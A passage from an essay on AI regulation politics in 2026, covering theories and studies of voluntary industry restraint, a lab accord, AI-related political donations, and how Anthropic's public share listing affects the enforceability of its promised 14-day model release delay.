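A simplified version shows why the chance of passage matters. Suppose a law would cut pollution by *L* tons and has a probability *p* of passing, and people will campaign for it only if they expect the campaign to cut at least *c* tons beyond what companies cut voluntarily. Companies can prevent the campaign with a voluntary cut of *L* − *c*/*p* tons. If *L* is 60, *c* is 20 and the law is certain to pass, they must cut 40 tons. If the law has an even chance, they must cut 20 tons. If it has a one in three chance, they don't need to cut anything.

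To test their theory, Maxwell and colleagues compared releases of toxic chemicals across American states between 1988 and 1992. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that releases fell faster where more people belonged to such groups. That supports the theory, but conservation-minded states also have customers and employees who dislike pollution, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a threatened law. The events at the AI labs raise the same difficulty.

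Under this theory, a probable veto would weaken voluntary restraint as well as legislation. A lab that thinks Trump will block a testing law has less reason to adopt the law's requirements voluntarily, unless it expects a Democratic president in 2029 to sign something stricter. That expectation could also make a lab want a mild law now, while it can still bargain with Trump. The theory also depends on people being able to see what companies do. Federal law has required factories to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s, but outsiders know little about how labs use unreleased models.

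Voluntary steps can also prevent stronger rules. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less supportive of strict environmental laws when they learned that companies had adopted modest voluntary programs. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

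The September accord comes close to that condition, because nearly all the leading American labs signed it. It has not satisfied Democrats, whose December bills are tougher than the one they backed in July. The accord is more likely to influence the Republican senators whose votes Democrats need, since a senator who would rather not regulate can say that the companies are already hiring auditors.

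Such programs may not work. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a code of conduct that American chemical companies adopted after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. The code had no real penalties for members that ignored it, and the accord has no penalties either. Members of Responsible Care improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside the program.

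### Political money

The industry has also tried to make legislators afraid to regulate it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were founding backers of Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI and raised $125 million in 2025. While OpenAI's chief executive was supporting a slower pace in September 2026, its president was a major donor to a group working against many of the politicians who wanted to require one. Brockman gave as an individual, but lawmakers who want to predict how OpenAI will respond to a bill should consider his donations as well as the chief executive's position.

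Anthropic took the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Musk's donations are harder to connect with AI policy. In January he gave $10 million to a group backing Nate Morris, a Republican running for the Senate in Kentucky, and he had earlier given to the party's main funds for House and Senate races.

Leading the Future was copying the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 crypto companies spent about $40 million against Sen. Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic who chaired the Banking Committee. He lost, and the following year Congress passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted. Spending like this can work without changing the outcome of many elections, because other members see a colleague's defeat and avoid the subject.

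The spending works only if its targets lose, and Leading the Future lost its one competitive race on election night. But it could still matter in 2028, when every House seat and a third of Senate seats are up for election. Primaries begin early that year, and a well-funded challenger could worry a member just as Democrats were trying to finish a bill.

### Investors

Technology shares fell sharply after the midterms, partly because of fears about the industry's spending. Revell reported that analysts expected that spending to stay strong in 2027 despite the Democratic victory. Anthropic raised $81 billion from investors in a share offering 16 days after the election.

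Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent, to close at $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay and asked Congress for stricter rules. The week before his November essay, it had dipped below the original $83, according to Parekh. A single day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what investors think about regulation. They may have agreed with Sacks that the plan would help Anthropic, or bought for unrelated reasons.

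Selling shares to the public makes some of Anthropic's promises easier to enforce. Investors can sue a listed company that knowingly misleads them about something important. They would struggle to sue if Anthropic later shortened a promised delay, because a company may change its plans. But if Anthropic said it was observing the 14-day wait when it was not, and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue without help from Congress or the president.
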